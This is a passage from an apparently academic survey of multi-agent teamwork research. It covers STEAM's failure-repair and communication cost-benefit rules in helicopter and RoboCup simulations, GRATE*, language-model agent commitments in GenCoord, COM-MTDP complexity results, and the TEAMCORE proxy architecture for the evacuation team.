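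Repair is impossible when no member can perform its role, or when a critical role is empty and no eligible substitute exists. The members then start a team plan called *complete failure*, which for the attack company means flying back to base. Since this is also a joint activity, no pilot should leave without telling the others. If only a subteam fails completely, its members conclude that it can no longer perform its role in the larger team. The larger team then has to decide from its own role relationships whether it can continue.

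### Results in three domains

Tambe applied STEAM to the attack company, the transport helicopters with their escorts, and a team for RoboCup, an international competition in robotic and simulated soccer.

| | Attack | Transport | RoboCup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team size | 2–8 | 3–16 | 11 |
| Levels in the team hierarchy | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Most subteams active at once | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Team plans | 17 | 14 | 11 |
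| Rules per agent | 1,575 | 1,333 | 454 |
| STEAM rules among them | 283 | 283 | 110 |
| Reuse of STEAM rules | first use | 100% | 38% |

All the rules carried over to Transport, even though its teams were up to twice as large and had an additional level of hierarchy. But the two helicopter domains are very similar, since they run in the same simulator and a crash is easy to see in either.

Soccer is a harder test of generality. Most of the rules the players couldn't use were for monitoring roles, repairing plans and warning of threats, and Tambe expected reuse to rise as the players got better at recognising failures. So the low reuse figure doesn't by itself show that the repair rules are wrong for soccer.

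By the time of the 1997 paper, teams built on STEAM had taken part in about ten military exercises, some with hundreds of other agents, and the expert pilots had evaluated them favourably. The soccer team easily beat the winner of a 1996 preliminary competition. These results depend on flying and playing skill as well as teamwork, so they don't show how much STEAM's rules contributed.

The nine breakdowns offer a more direct test. Tambe reports that STEAM addresses all nine and that benchmark runs of the attack mission avoided almost all of the earlier teamwork failures, though he doesn't say how many runs there were. The duty to report covers the commander who flew home alone and the pilot who destroyed a vehicle. The protocol for starting a plan deals with the pilot who left early and the members who were too busy to receive their instructions. Before STEAM, the company didn't realise that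 its mission was over when every helicopter had run out of ammunition. Now its members learn of each other's shortages and can infer from the OR-combination that nobody is left to attack.

Three of the breakdowns involved scouting, and STEAM fully repairs only the one in which the orders assigned no scouts. If the scout crashes, or if only the scout survives, repair is impossible and whoever is left goes home. This is far better than waiting forever, but the mission still fails. Tambe doesn't explain why the company can replace a scout it never had but not one that has crashed, but the check for conflicting duties is a likely reason. The attack company never had more than two active subteams. If neither has orders to scout, one can go while the other waits, but if the scouting subteam crashes, the only one left is needed for the waiting role.

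In the ninth breakdown, two companies accidentally used the same radio channels, and one missed a message from its commander. STEAM's leader would repeat the message if it got no response, though Tambe concedes that this does not solve Halpern and Moses's general problem.

### GRATE*, an earlier system for electricity networks

GRATE*, a working system based on joint intentions, came before STEAM. Jennings built it for agents that diagnose faults in electricity networks, after running into much the same problems as the helicopter programmers. Jennings reports in *Coordination Through Joint Intentions in Industrial Multi-Agent Systems* that its predecessor, GRATE, worked until something unexpected happened. Agents then kept working on goals that a teammate knew to be obsolete, dropped requests without telling whoever had made them, and waited for the results of tasks that others had abandoned.

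The remedy was a model called *joint responsibility*, in which members commit to a shared plan as well as a shared goal. Each commitment has its own conditions for ending, because a team whose plan fails should usually make a new plan rather than abandon the goal. *Using joint responsibility to coordinate collaborative problem solving in dynamic environments* (Jennings and Mamdani, 1999; first presented in 1992) describes a team of three agents. One analyses alarms from the network, another identifies the faulty equipment, and the third works out which area has lost power. If the first agent discovers that a fault was only temporary, it has to tell the other two, because they are diagnosing a fault that no longer exists.

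The agent that notices the need for joint action becomes the leader. It asks who is willing to take part, chooses a plan, and proposes a time for each action. Members have more say in this process than STEAM's subordinates have in choosing a plan. If a proposed time clashes with a more important commitment, a member replies with a later time, and the leader adjusts the rest of the schedule.

Jennings and Mamdani compared these agents with two alternatives. "Selfish" agents formed joint plans in the same way, but an agent that discovered a plan was doomed stopped work without telling anyone. "Implicit" groups formed no joint intentions, though their members passed on information they expected to interest others. They varied how often the joint action became unsustainable and measured how long agents kept working after that point, averaged over the three agents and 100 runs. The responsible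 team wasted significantly less effort than the others, and the selfish team wasted the most.

This tests the duty to report more directly than Tambe's exercises do, because the responsible and selfish teams differ mainly in whether members report failures. But the measure favours teams that report, since it counts the work done after a failure and leaves out the overhead of setting up the team and sending messages. That overhead was visible in the same experiments, where the responsible team always started later than the implicit one, and its start and finish times rose more steeply as messages became slower.

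Tambe argues that STEAM goes further than GRATE* because it handles deep hierarchies of joint plans, supports larger teams, and replaces members that fail. He also says that GRATE* had not been shown to be reusable across domains. This is a little ungenerous, because according to Jennings the original GRATE had run both the electricity application and a system for diagnosing faults in a particle accelerator without adding to its built-in knowledge.

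### Commitments between language-model agents

Researchers have recently applied explicit commitments to agents that run on language models and can coordinate just by talking to each other. *GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites joint intentions, SharedPlans and STEAM among the accounts it builds on. It studies pairs of agents in the game Minecraft, each with information that the other lacks. In one task, agent A knows that somebody has ordered a crafting table, and agent B knows which of them is supposed to make it. A should hand over planks if B is supposed to make the table, and the finished table otherwise.

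A proposal in GenCoord specifies both the sender's own actions and what it wants its partner to do next. Fixed rules, not a language model, check whether the two agents' parts fit together. If they do, the agents have a pair of commitments:

```
C(A, B, true, H)    A owes B the handoff H, unconditionally
C(B, A, H, T)       B owes A the final outcome T, once H has happened
```

The software checks the agents' inventories and the game world to see whether they have fulfilled their commitments. Either agent can also propose a different division of work, and no commitment forms if an agent rejects a proposal, as in Smith and Cohen's protocol. But the notation comes from separate research on obligations between agents and contains no joint goal or mutual belief, so GenCoord is more a relative of STEAM than an implementation of the same theory.

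Zhu and colleagues trained a small language model, with 0.8 billion parameters, to write its proposals in a compact code. They compared this with free-form conversation and with a wordier structured format that held the same information. All three methods succeeded in all 128 tasks. The compact code cut the median time agents took to reach a commitment by 68.2 per cent, from 7.13 seconds with conversation to 2.27 seconds. But the wordier format took 7.07 seconds, so the time saved came from shorter messages, not from making the commitments explicit.

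Longer commitments improved the results. On types of task absent from their training, agents that committed to several steps at once succeeded 98.1 per cent of the time, compared with 91.3 per cent for agents that committed to one step at a time. The agents that committed to several steps also made fewer decisions, an average of 1.98 instead of 2.91.

The agents could keep their commitments and still do the wrong job. In one test, Zhu and colleagues deliberately gave agents the wrong reply about who should do the crafting. The agents formed 403 commitments and fulfilled every one, but they didn't complete the task as assigned in any of the 480 trials. A STEAM team can make the same kind of error, because subordinates conform to the leader's choice of plan even if it is a bad one.

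The experiments used only two agents, reliable messages and worlds that didn't change by themselves. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure the overhead of revising a long commitment when circumstances change. The experiments also didn't test STEAM's method of finding a substitute in language-model teams, because there was no third agent to take over if one failed.

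## How STEAM decides when a message is worth sending

Joint intentions theory requires a team to reach mutual belief whenever it starts or ends a joint activity. If STEAM's pilots did this by radio every time, a company of eight would need eight broadcasts to start one team plan (the leader's request and seven confirmations) and at least one more to end it. If the whole company carried out each of the attack mission's 17 team plans once, it would send at least 153 messages. Some activities, such as flying to the next waypoint, recur and would add more. In hostile territory, transmitting can put the helicopters at risk.

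### Mutual belief without messages

Tambe points out that the theory commits members to attaining mutual belief, but doesn't require them to do it by sending messages. When a company flies past a landmark in clear weather, each pilot can see it and assume the others see it too, so a radio message would add nothing. STEAM therefore has a pilot send a message only if the expected benefit to the team exceeds the cost.

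This defence works well for the landmark, but less well when a pilot stays silent because a misunderstanding would do little harm. The pilot then knows that some teammates may be uninformed and still doesn't tell them. Under STEAM's algorithm, the pilot also updates its own copy of the team state and ends the plan whether or not it has sent a message, so its record of what the team mutually believes may be false. Tambe claims only that communicating selectively is "not necessarily a violation" of the theory, which seems about right.

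### Deriving the rule

Suppose a pilot learns a fact that ends a team plan. The team gains a benefit B from ending the plan together. With probability τ, some teammates don't know the fact yet. If the pilot says nothing and they don't know, the team pays the miscoordination cost, Cmt. Sending a message costs Cc and, assuming that the radio works, informs everyone. The expected values to the team are:

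```
stay silent:   (1 − τ)·B + τ·(B − Cmt)  =  B − τ·Cmt
send:          B − Cc

send if        τ·Cmt > Cc
```

B drops out because the team receives it either way. If only one pilot is left, τ is zero and the pilot never transmits.

STEAM applies the same reasoning to starting a plan. The members exchange requests and confirmations only if γ·Cme > Cc, where γ is the probability that the team is not yet jointly committed and Cme is the penalty for starting without that commitment.

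Sometimes a pilot can't tell whether an event really ends the plan. An enemy tank near the route may or may not be a threat to the company. Tambe writes δ for the probability that the plan is over, and adds a nuisance cost, Cn, for making the team abandon a plan that was still good:

```
stay silent:         δ·(B − τ·Cmt)
announce the end:    δ·B − (1 − δ)·Cn − Cc

announce if          δ·τ·Cmt > Cc + (1 − δ)·Cn
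```

When δ is 1, this reduces to the first rule. When δ is small and false alarms have a high nuisance cost, the pilot would not report a possible danger. Tambe therefore adds a weaker message, which reports a *threat* to the joint intention without calling on the team to end the plan. It has no nuisance cost, but its benefit is only B − Cε.

That reduced benefit appears only in Tambe's text. The decision tree printed beside it has branches for announcing the end and for staying silent, with payoffs of B, −Cn, B − Cmt and 0, and no branch for a threat message. Tambe also gives no inequality for choosing one. If the reduced benefit simply replaces B when the plan really is over, the missing branch would be:

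```
warn of a threat:    δ·(B − Cε) − Cc

better than silence if            δ·τ·Cmt > Cc + δ·Cε
better than announcing the end if (1 − δ)·Cn > δ·Cε
```

This reading agrees with Tambe's statement that a pilot should announce the end when δ is 1, because the nuisance term is then zero and the only loss from a warning is Cε.

The following values are invented to show how the rules work. A message costs 2, a false alarm costs 40, and Cε is 10.

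| Event | δ | τ | Cmt | Expected loss from silence | Cost of announcing the end | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoint reached, clear weather | 1 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 2 | Silence |
| Waypoint reached, poor visibility | 1 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 2 | Announce |
| Enemy tanks on the route | 1 | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 2 | Announce |
| Distant vehicle, perhaps hostile | 0.3 | 0.5 | 100 | 15 | 2 + 0.7 × 40 = 30 | Threat message |

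The pilot reports the tanks even though its teammates have probably seen them, because a misunderstanding would be very damaging. For the distant vehicle, announcing the end of the plan would have a higher expected loss than staying silent. But a warning has an expected loss of only 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 5, compared with 15 without one.

### Balanced, cautious and reckless teams

Tambe tested the rule by comparing three versions of the attack company, all with the same cost settings. The *balanced* team followed the rule. The *cautious* team always communicated, as a literal reading of the theory suggests. The *reckless* team communicated only when the penalty for miscoordination was high.

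In the first experiment, teams of four helicopters flew the mission under six conditions. The first was the normal mission. In the second, all the pilots could hear radio messages that had previously reached only the commander. The third raised the cost of communication from low to medium, and the fourth also made it less important for the company to attack simultaneously. The fifth was the normal mission in poor visibility, and the sixth added the option of halting at certain points on the way.

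The balanced team completed the mission under all six conditions. It sent fewer messages when the pilots shared radio channels or when the communication cost was higher. It sent more when visibility was poor, because the pilots could no longer assume that everyone had noticed a waypoint. It also sent more when the pilots had the option of halting, because they had to agree on whether to stop or fly on.

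The cautious team also completed every mission, but sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. The reckless team failed. Under normal conditions, it got stuck on the way to the battle position because nobody sent a message with only a medium miscoordination cost, even though the others very likely didn't have the information. Tambe designed the second condition to get this team past that point by letting the pilots overhear the missing information. They then reached the battle position but got stuck there because other messages weren't sent.

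STEAM was meant to prevent much the same kind of breakdown. The reckless pilots had explicit team plans and a general model of teamwork, but their setting for when to communicate was wrong. How well STEAM keeps teammates from being abandoned therefore depends partly on its designers' cost estimates.

Tambe then varied the size of the team. In the attack mission, the reckless team sent no messages. The cautious team again sent at least 10 to 20 times as many as the balanced team, and with more than six helicopters the simulation could no longer run in real time. That limit depends on the hardware, since each team ran on a single 1990s workstation, but the ratio of messages doesn't.

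The transport mission produced a similar ratio, and the cautious team reached its limit at seven helicopters. But here the reckless team succeeded with only one or two messages, far fewer than the balanced team sent. Tambe accepts that the balanced team could be more selective. When he changed the scenario so that the transports arrived late at the rendezvous, the reckless team behaved inappropriately, while the balanced team still coped. Some of the balanced team's extra messages guarded against problems like this, so we can't tell from a single successful scenario whether it sent too many.

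The timing of the messages also differed. Tambe divided the attack mission into phases and measured how much of a pilot's activity in each phase was team activity. The cautious team's share of messages rose and fell with this measure (a correlation of 0.80), whereas the balanced team's did not (−0.34). The balanced pilots could work closely together without talking as long as things went smoothly.

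### Where the estimates come from

STEAM rates each quantity as low, medium or high, instead of using exact numbers like those in the table above, and combines the ratings with rules. Under one rule, for example, the expected loss from silence is medium if the miscoordination cost is high and the chance that teammates are uninformed is low. Under another, the pilot sends the message if that loss is medium and the cost of communicating is low.

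To estimate τ, a pilot assumes that its teammates have the same senses it does, and so that those flying with it can see anything it can see. Designers have to add knowledge about other sources of information, such as who can hear which radio channel.

The pilot estimates γ from its own recent activities. If it picked the next plan at random from several equally good ones, γ is high because its teammates may have picked differently. If there was only one option, γ depends on the previous activity. It is low if the team has just finished another plan together, since the team is probably ready to start the next one, and high if some members were not part of the previous activity. It is also low if nothing came before, as when the plan is the first step of a larger activity.

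Two pilots can make different estimates. A pilot that wrongly assumes the team is committed will start work, then stop and join in when it hears the others still exchanging requests. If a pilot wrongly expects an exchange, it will wait for messages that never come. When that pilot hears something unexpected, it infers which step the others have reached and catches up.

STEAM sets δ to 1 if the fact matches a condition that the designer has listed for ending the plan. Otherwise, it calculates δ from the formulas for how a plan depends on its members' roles. If any one member's performance is enough for the plan to succeed, δ falls as the team gets larger. δ is therefore low when one pilot in a company of eight runs out of ammunition during the attack, so the pilot reports a threat instead of calling off the engagement.

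The designer supplies all the costs. Scerri and colleagues, who included Tambe, later criticised STEAM for relying on explicit, static values for both the cost and probability of miscoordination. They argued that designers can't feasibly specify these values in complex settings where many plans may interact. STEAM also needs a team plan for each important piece of information before it can evaluate whether to communicate it.

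Calling the probabilities "static" is a little unfair, since the balanced team changed its estimates when visibility fell. The criticism does apply to the miscoordination costs. Designers can set a different cost for each plan, but they have to guess it before the mission, and the harm from a misunderstanding depends on what else the team is doing at that moment. The assumption of identical senses is also much less plausible for a team of robots, software and people than for a company of similar helicopters.

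### How far the rule is from optimal

Tambe's experiments show that the rule beats two extremes, but not how much better a team could do. Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, address this with a formal model, COM-MTDP, that they first presented in 2002:

```
⟨S, A, Σ, P, Ω, O, B, R⟩
```

S is the set of possible states of the world. A contains the members' actions, Σ their messages, and Ω the things they can observe. P gives the probability that an action changes the world in a certain way, and O the probability that members observe certain things. B is the set of possible beliefs, where a member's belief is everything it has observed or heard so far. R is a single reward for the whole team, minus a penalty for sending messages.

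Each member has one policy for choosing messages based on its beliefs and another for choosing actions. The value of a set of policies is the team's expected total reward over a fixed number of steps. Mutual belief has value in this model only if it leads the team to act better, so researchers can test whether joint intentions theory should require it.

Pynadath and Tambe first ask how hard it is to determine whether a team has policies that earn at least a given reward. For two or more members, the general problem is NEXP-complete. It is among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. The proof relies on an earlier result that the problem is already this hard for teams that can't communicate, a special case of the model.

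| | Each member can observe the full state | Members can work out the state by pooling observations | Pooled observations may leave doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | P-complete | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete |
| Messages at a cost | P-complete | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete |
| Free messages | P-complete | P-complete | PSPACE-complete |

P-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time, while PSPACE-complete problems need only polynomial memory but may take very long to solve. The problem is easier when sending messages carries no penalty, because members can tell each other everything and plan as if they were one agent. When there is a penalty, each member has to consider what the others might have seen and what they would do about it.

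These results concern the worst case, but they help explain why STEAM has human experts write the team plans and leaves only communication to a simple rule. Pynadath and Tambe therefore also derive a *locally optimal* rule for a narrower decision. It covers whether a member that has just learned, before its teammates, that the team has achieved its goal should tell them immediately or never. The member should tell them if the expected loss from leaving them uninformed is at least as great as the expected cost of the message. This rule has the same form as STEAM's inequality, but the calculation covers every possible history and future of the team. Its running time can grow exponentially with the length of the mission, whereas STEAM's rule takes constant time.

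Pynadath and Tambe compared the policies in a small simulation with two helicopters, an escort and a transport, and an enemy radar somewhere on their route. The transport has to fly low, at half speed, until it sees the escort destroy the radar or the escort tells it that the radar is destroyed. If neither happens, it keeps flying low, and the team gets a lower reward because it arrives late. They varied both the transport's chance of seeing the destruction and the penalty for sending a message from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gives 121 combinations.

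They measured the expected reward that each policy lost compared with the locally optimal one:

| Policy | Mean loss | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always tell | 0.161 | 1.000 |
| Never tell | 0.160 | 0.700 |
| STEAM, low miscoordination cost | 0.063 | 0.587 |
| STEAM, medium miscoordination cost | 0.083 | 0.587 |

The always-tell policy represents Jennings's agents. His own experiments had not included a penalty for sending messages. With one included, always telling still beat silence in many of the combinations, but was no better on average. It did worst when the penalty was high and the transport would probably have seen the explosion anyway.

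STEAM cut the average loss by about 50 to 60 percent compared with either fixed policy. But the averages give equal weight to all 121 combinations, which may not be equally common in practice. Pynadath and Tambe also left out a high setting for the miscoordination cost because it did worse than the other two, so a designer who set it too high would have got a worse result than the table suggests.

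Much of STEAM's loss arises because, for a given visibility and message cost, the escort either always reports or never reports. The locally optimal policy also depends on where the transport is. If the transport still has most of the route ahead, a message is worth sending even at a high message cost, because the transport can then fly the rest at full speed. If it has nearly arrived, the message would save very little time.

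In many of the combinations, the locally optimal escort sometimes stays silent even though the transport may not know about the radar. The team then fails to reach mutual belief, but does better than if the escort had sent a message. This is a stronger defence of selective communication than Tambe's original one, because it suggests that following joint intentions theory may be a mistake in the cases where STEAM's silence departs from it.

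STEAM can also send too many messages. The 1997 paper treated the balanced team's unnecessary messages in the transport mission as an exception. Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2005) concede in *Conflicts in teamwork* that STEAM generally tends to over-communicate when teammates can observe little and messages carry a high penalty.

A full search for the best possible policy found a cleverer solution that nobody had programmed into the model. When the transport had a good chance of seeing the explosion, the escort waited one step after destroying the radar, watched how far the transport moved, and sent a message only if the transport was still flying slowly. This policy improved on the locally optimal one by only 0.011 on average, and the search took more than 150 minutes, compared with under five seconds for the locally optimal policy.

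Even the faster calculation was practical only because the example had two helicopters and one fact to report. It also assumed that messages always arrive instantly and that the designer knows all the probabilities and rewards. Scerri and colleagues wanted to use the model for their mixed teams of robots, agents and people, but expected the exponential calculation to become unmanageable with many facts. In 2005, Tambe and colleagues still couldn't easily build large teams from automatically generated policies, and proposed using the model to analyse and improve communication in teams with human-written plans.

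## TEAMCORE: moving teamwork reasoning out of the agent and into a proxy

The civilian evacuation team needed a route planner written in C++ and a database tool written in Lisp, and neither had any code for dealing with teammates. Building STEAM into them would have meant getting their source code and rewriting STEAM's roughly 300 Soar rules in each language.

TEAMCORE gives each such program a proxy instead. Pynadath and colleagues describe the proxy as a "purely social agent". It runs STEAM's rules, stores the team plan and exchanges messages with the other proxies, but it can't see the battlefield, fly a helicopter or plan a route. The program it represents, called a *domain agent*, does that work and can do it without any information that it belongs to a team. The proxies are also Soar programs, so they could run STEAM's rules without translation.

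The proxies now hold the joint commitments, and the route planner only answers requests for routes. If the planner finds that no safe route exists, its proxy must tell the team.

### The evacuation team

In the simulated rescue, the helicopters fly in formation to a landing zone, pick up the civilians and take them to a safe area. The system plans their route around known obstacles and changes it when necessary.

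| Domain agent | Developer | Language and operating system | Part in the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuickSet | Oregon Graduate Institute | C++, Windows NT | Passes on the commander's locations and the number of helicopters |
| Route planner | Carnegie Mellon University | C++, Windows NT | Turns a start and an end point into a list of points to fly through |
| Ariadne | Information Sciences Institute | Lisp, Unix | Returns the known hazards in a given area |
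| Helicopter pilots | Information Sciences Institute | Soar, Unix | Fly the escorts and transports |

QuickSet came from the group of Philip Cohen, one of the originators of joint intentions theory. It is a collection of agents, but TEAMCORE treats it as a single agent and gives it one proxy.

The published descriptions give different team sizes. The 1999 paper's introduction lists four escorts and four transports, which, with the other three agents, makes eleven. Its account of the software mentions sixteen helicopters in "the full implementation" without explaining the difference. A year later, Tambe and colleagues describe eleven agents with eleven proxies, eight of them for helicopters, so their measurements apply to the smaller team. The 1999 paper also gives the number of programming languages as four, but its list of agents contains only the three in the table.

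### What the programmer writes

Developers control the team through a *team-oriented program*, which specifies the team's organisation, plans and constraints but not the messages needed for coordination. Gil Tidhar had used the term since 1993 for a framework that could turn team plans into individual plans with the necessary messages. According to Pynadath and colleagues, Tidhar gave little attention in that framework to reusing agents built on other architectures.

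TEAMCORE's version assumes that every available agent has a capability description, much like the declaration of a function in ordinary programming. It lists the tasks the agent can perform, the information a request has to contain and what the agent returns:

```
Route-Planner
    plan-route
        input:   start point, end point   (latitude-longitude)
        output:  list of points           (latitude-longitude)

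Helicopter
    fly-coordinated
        input:   distance (metres), angle (degrees),
                 relative altitude (feet)
    monitor-helicopter
        input:   a helicopter
        output:  that helicopter's status
```

A task can end, like planning a route, or be ongoing, like a pilot flying in formation. Monitoring also counts as a task, although the pilot only has to watch.

The programmer then describes the organisation as a hierarchy, with individual roles at the bottom and teams above them. The whole team consists of a flight team, divided into escorts and transports, and three individual roles: obtaining orders, planning routes and obtaining safety information. Each role has a list of required capabilities. QuickSet fills the role of obtaining orders because it can supply the mission's details. Another program with the same capability might replace it without a change to the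 plans.

A second hierarchy contains the plans. Part of it looks like this, with the responsible team or role in brackets:

```
Evacuate                          [whole team]
    Process-Orders                [whole team]
        Obtain-Orders             [Orders-Obtainer]
    Process-Routes                [whole team]
        Plan-Routes               [Route-Planner]
    Execute-Mission               [whole team]
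        Fly-Flight-Plan           [whole team]
            Fly-Control-Route     [whole team]
        Landing-Maneuvers         [whole team]
            Mask-Observe          [Escort]
            Pickup                [Transport]
```

As in STEAM, the programmer lists the conditions for starting and ending each team plan, but writes no instructions for carrying out the plans at the bottom level. For example, Obtain-Orders contains no instructions because whichever agent fills the role is supposed to know how to obtain orders.

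Finally, the programmer adds constraints on the order of activities. During the landing, the escorts watch from concealed positions while the transports pick up the civilians. These two plans run in parallel, but the transports must not start the pickup until the escorts are in position and observing. STEAM's general rules couldn't supply this constraint, since it depends on knowing how helicopters land in hostile territory.

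Programmers enter all this through a graphical tool with one pane each for plans, organisation and agents. If they try to give the route planner the role of obtaining orders, the tool displays a crossed-out icon because the planner lacks the required capability. The finished program becomes a file of Soar code for the proxies.

The proxies generate the rest while the mission runs. They make sure that everyone starts the same plan at the same time, even when several plans are possible, and ends it together. They also send the domain agents their tasks and look for a replacement if an agent fails.

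### One landing, step by step

The published account describes the mechanism in general terms. Applied to the landing, it works roughly as follows:

1. The plan hierarchy assigns Mask-Observe to the escort subteam. The escort pilots fill the roles in that subteam, so their proxies jointly commit to the plan.
2. Each of these proxies looks up how its pilot accepts tasks and sends it a request to take up its concealed position.
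3. The proxy also checks which events would matter to the plan and which of them its pilot can observe. It sends the pilot a monitoring request for those, such as the location of its own helicopter.
4. The pilot reports its location. The proxy translates this into a private belief that the escort is in position.
5. Using STEAM's rule for weighing a message against its cost, the proxy decides to broadcast the news. The other proxies add it to their copies of the team state.
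6. Once the transports' proxies have a record that the escorts are in position and observing, the constraint is satisfied. They send their own pilots a request to begin the pickup.

Proxies and agents exchange requests and reports in KQML, a standard message language for software agents, so a proxy written in Soar can communicate with a planner written in C++.

The monitoring request in step 3 has no counterpart in STEAM. A STEAM pilot could compare its observations directly with the conditions of its team plans, because both were in the same program. TEAMCORE separates them, so a pilot can detect a helicopter crash but not whether the helicopter belonged to the team, while the proxy has the list of team members but can't detect the crash. Pynadath and colleagues therefore extended the proxies to derive monitoring requests automatically from the plan's conditions and the agent's capability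 description.

This is one drawback of moving the rules out of the agents. A STEAM pilot could notice an event itself, but a TEAMCORE proxy has to send the agent a request and get a reply, and it can ask only about events that the capability description covers. If the description omits a relevant event, a pilot may see it without the team ever finding out.

The proxies can also request too much monitoring, because TEAMCORE asks every agent capable of observing a condition to monitor it. All eight pilots may therefore watch for the same event. This redundancy helps if the enemy shoots down one of the observers, but otherwise it wastes the pilots' effort. Pynadath and colleagues had no method yet for choosing how many observers to ask.

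### How KARMA finds agents for the roles

KARMA, the Knowledgeable Agent Resources Manager Assistant, found agents to fill the roles named in a team-oriented program. *Building dynamic agent organizations in cyberspace* (Tambe, Pynadath and Chauvat, 2000) presented it as part of a combined Karma-Teamcore framework.

KARMA receives the finished program from the graphical tool and works out what expertise the roles require. It then searches for suitable candidates by querying directory services, including *middle agents*, which help other agents find each other. KARMA, the developer, or both together match the candidates it finds to roles. The proxies then take over, while KARMA records how the agents perform. On later runs, it can give each proxy the average, shortest and longest response times of its domain agent.

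KARMA is a central service, but the proxies don't depend on it to coordinate during the mission. Tambe and colleagues contrast this with the Open Agent Architecture, in which agents found each other through central facilitators and communicated through a shared blackboard. A central component like these can become a bottleneck, and the whole team suffers if it fails. Having one proxy per agent avoids this but requires more messages. Pynadath and colleagues considered letting one proxy represent several agents, which would reduce the number of messages but give each proxy more work and make its failure more damaging.

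With KARMA, the programmer still has to break the mission down into plans. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Manager Agent" that would split a goal into a graph of tasks itself, as well as allocate the tasks to human and AI workers and monitor their progress. It presents this as a research challenge because managing complex workflows with many agents is still difficult, even though AI has become good at individual tasks.

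### Doing without a slow agent

STEAM's repair rules deal with members that fail. An agent that takes two minutes to answer a query hasn't failed, but the helicopters may be better off leaving without the answer. TEAMCORE therefore lets the programmer mark some plans as optional, and the proxies decide together whether to include them.

The decision uses two kinds of numbers from the developer:

```
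Pr(s₁ | s₀, a)    the probability that carrying out plan a in state s₀
                  leads to state s₁
U(s, a)           the value to the team of carrying out plan a in state s
```

The proxies choose the sequence of plans with the highest expected value. The full calculation would be impractical, so Tambe and colleagues simplified it. Each state includes only what matters to the optional plans, such as how long the route is and whether it crosses a no-fly zone. The calculation covers only the more abstract plans in the hierarchy, and the value of most plans is the negative of the time they take. Only two of the evacuation's roughly 40 team plans were optional, which left four sequences to compare.

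Route planning, for example, has no value in itself, but flying is worth more on a clear route than on one that crosses a no-fly zone. If we ignore changes in the length of the route, planning is worthwhile when:

```
p · r · [ U(clear, fly) − U(crossing, fly) ]  >  time cost of planning
```

Here p is the probability that the original route crosses a no-fly zone, and r is the probability that the planner then finds a way around it. The developers set r very high. If the planner takes longer than usual, its proxy recalculates with the new time cost and may end the step early.

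The group tested this on the query to Ariadne, which returns the locations of missiles along the route. If there are missiles, the helicopters have to fly at a higher altitude, where they are out of range but slower. They could skip the query and fly high, so the query can save time only if it shows that the lower altitude is safe. When the group varied Ariadne's response time, the proxies skipped the query once the response took more than 15 seconds. This threshold is specific to the mission and to its designers' decision to measure losses only in time.

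In the evacuation team, this flexibility also makes up for a weakness in STEAM's repairs. A spare helicopter can replace one that crashes, but no other agent in the team has the capabilities of the route planner or Ariadne. If either stops responding, the proxies can at best carry on without it.

### Following a team that sends few messages

The eleven proxies exchanged about 100 messages during the evacuation, or around two and a half per team plan. Sending so few messages keeps communication overhead low but makes the team hard to follow from outside. For instance, after the proxies agree to obtain orders, they may send no messages during the next few steps, so an observer can't tell which step the team has reached.

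Tambe and colleagues used a monitoring proxy that listens to the messages the team already sends, so that proxies don't have to report their state continually. The monitoring proxy uses these messages to list the plans that could be under way. It also learns from earlier runs which plans normally come with a message, so if no message has arrived, it can infer that the team hasn't started any of those plans.

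This helped, but the people watching the rehearsal still complained that they couldn't tell whether the helicopters were carrying out the landing or flying to or from the landing zone. The proxies responded by changing their estimates of the costs and benefits of communicating, so that they would exchange messages when they started the landing. This was the 24th exchange in the run, but it made the team's progress much clearer from the 16th onward, probably because the monitoring proxy could now rule out the landing until it heard the new exchange.

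STEAM's rule for sending messages is based only on the harm that a misunderstanding would do within the team. By that standard, the proxies were right to start the landing without a message, since they coordinated well enough without one. The people watching needed the message for a reason other than team coordination, and the rule didn't cover them until the group adjusted it.

### How much work the proxies saved

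Pynadath and colleagues compared TEAMCORE with having programmers write special-purpose proxies for the evacuation. The 1999 program had 18 joint goals and would have needed 54 message routines at three per goal, the rate in Tambe's estimate for the attack mission. For the later program, Tambe and colleagues estimated about ten coordination plans for each of the 40 team plans, or around 400. With TEAMCORE, they wrote no coordination plans for communication between proxies.

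Like Tambe's earlier figures for STEAM, these are designers' estimates of work that nobody did. Pynadath and colleagues say more rigorous experiments are needed and propose comparing the effort of building the same team with different methods.

Adding the route planner, the last agent to join the team, gives a better idea of where the effort went. The group added a role for it to the organisation and the Process-Routes branch to the plan hierarchy. The teamwork model already supported most of the communication, such as passing a new route on to the others. Most of the coding went into specifying the route planner's message formats and the constraints on its tasks. TEAMCORE had therefore removed much of the coordination work, but connecting a new program to its proxy still took effort, which the estimates of 54 and 400 routines don't include.

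There is less evidence on robustness. The first system generated the right requests and completed the evacuation, and by 2000 the group had often demonstrated it outside the laboratory. Pynadath and colleagues suggested measuring team performance under different numbers and types of failure, but neither their paper nor the follow-up by Tambe and colleagues reports such a test. The Ariadne experiment covers a slow agent, not one that crashes, and none of the experiments disabled a proxy. The case that TEAMCORE can recover from failures rests mainly on its use of STEAM's rules, which had worked for pilots that could see a crash themselves.

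### Agents that still had to change

The group wanted to reuse existing agents without modification but had to change two of the four kinds. QuickSet and the route planner gave locations in latitude and longitude, but the pilots used a different coordinate system, so the group rewrote part of the pilots' code. The route planner had been designed for tanks and could return points less than ten metres apart. Helicopters following these routes flew jerkily, so the planner's developers changed it to return fewer points.

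Both changes were possible only because the developers were available and willing to help. Pynadath and colleagues would have preferred TEAMCORE to recognise a mismatch during the mission and call in a translator agent. A capability description might have been enough to reveal the first mismatch, because it states the units. It wouldn't have revealed the second, because tank routes and helicopter routes are both lists of latitude and longitude points.

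To detect such differences, the agents would need a shared *ontology*, an agreed set of terms with fixed meanings, or a way to translate between their own terms. Pynadath and colleagues recognised this need but left it out of scope. They also hadn't fully implemented their language for describing capabilities, so the 1999 system couldn't assemble a team automatically at run time. Instead, they assumed that an agent was available to meet each plan's exact requirements.

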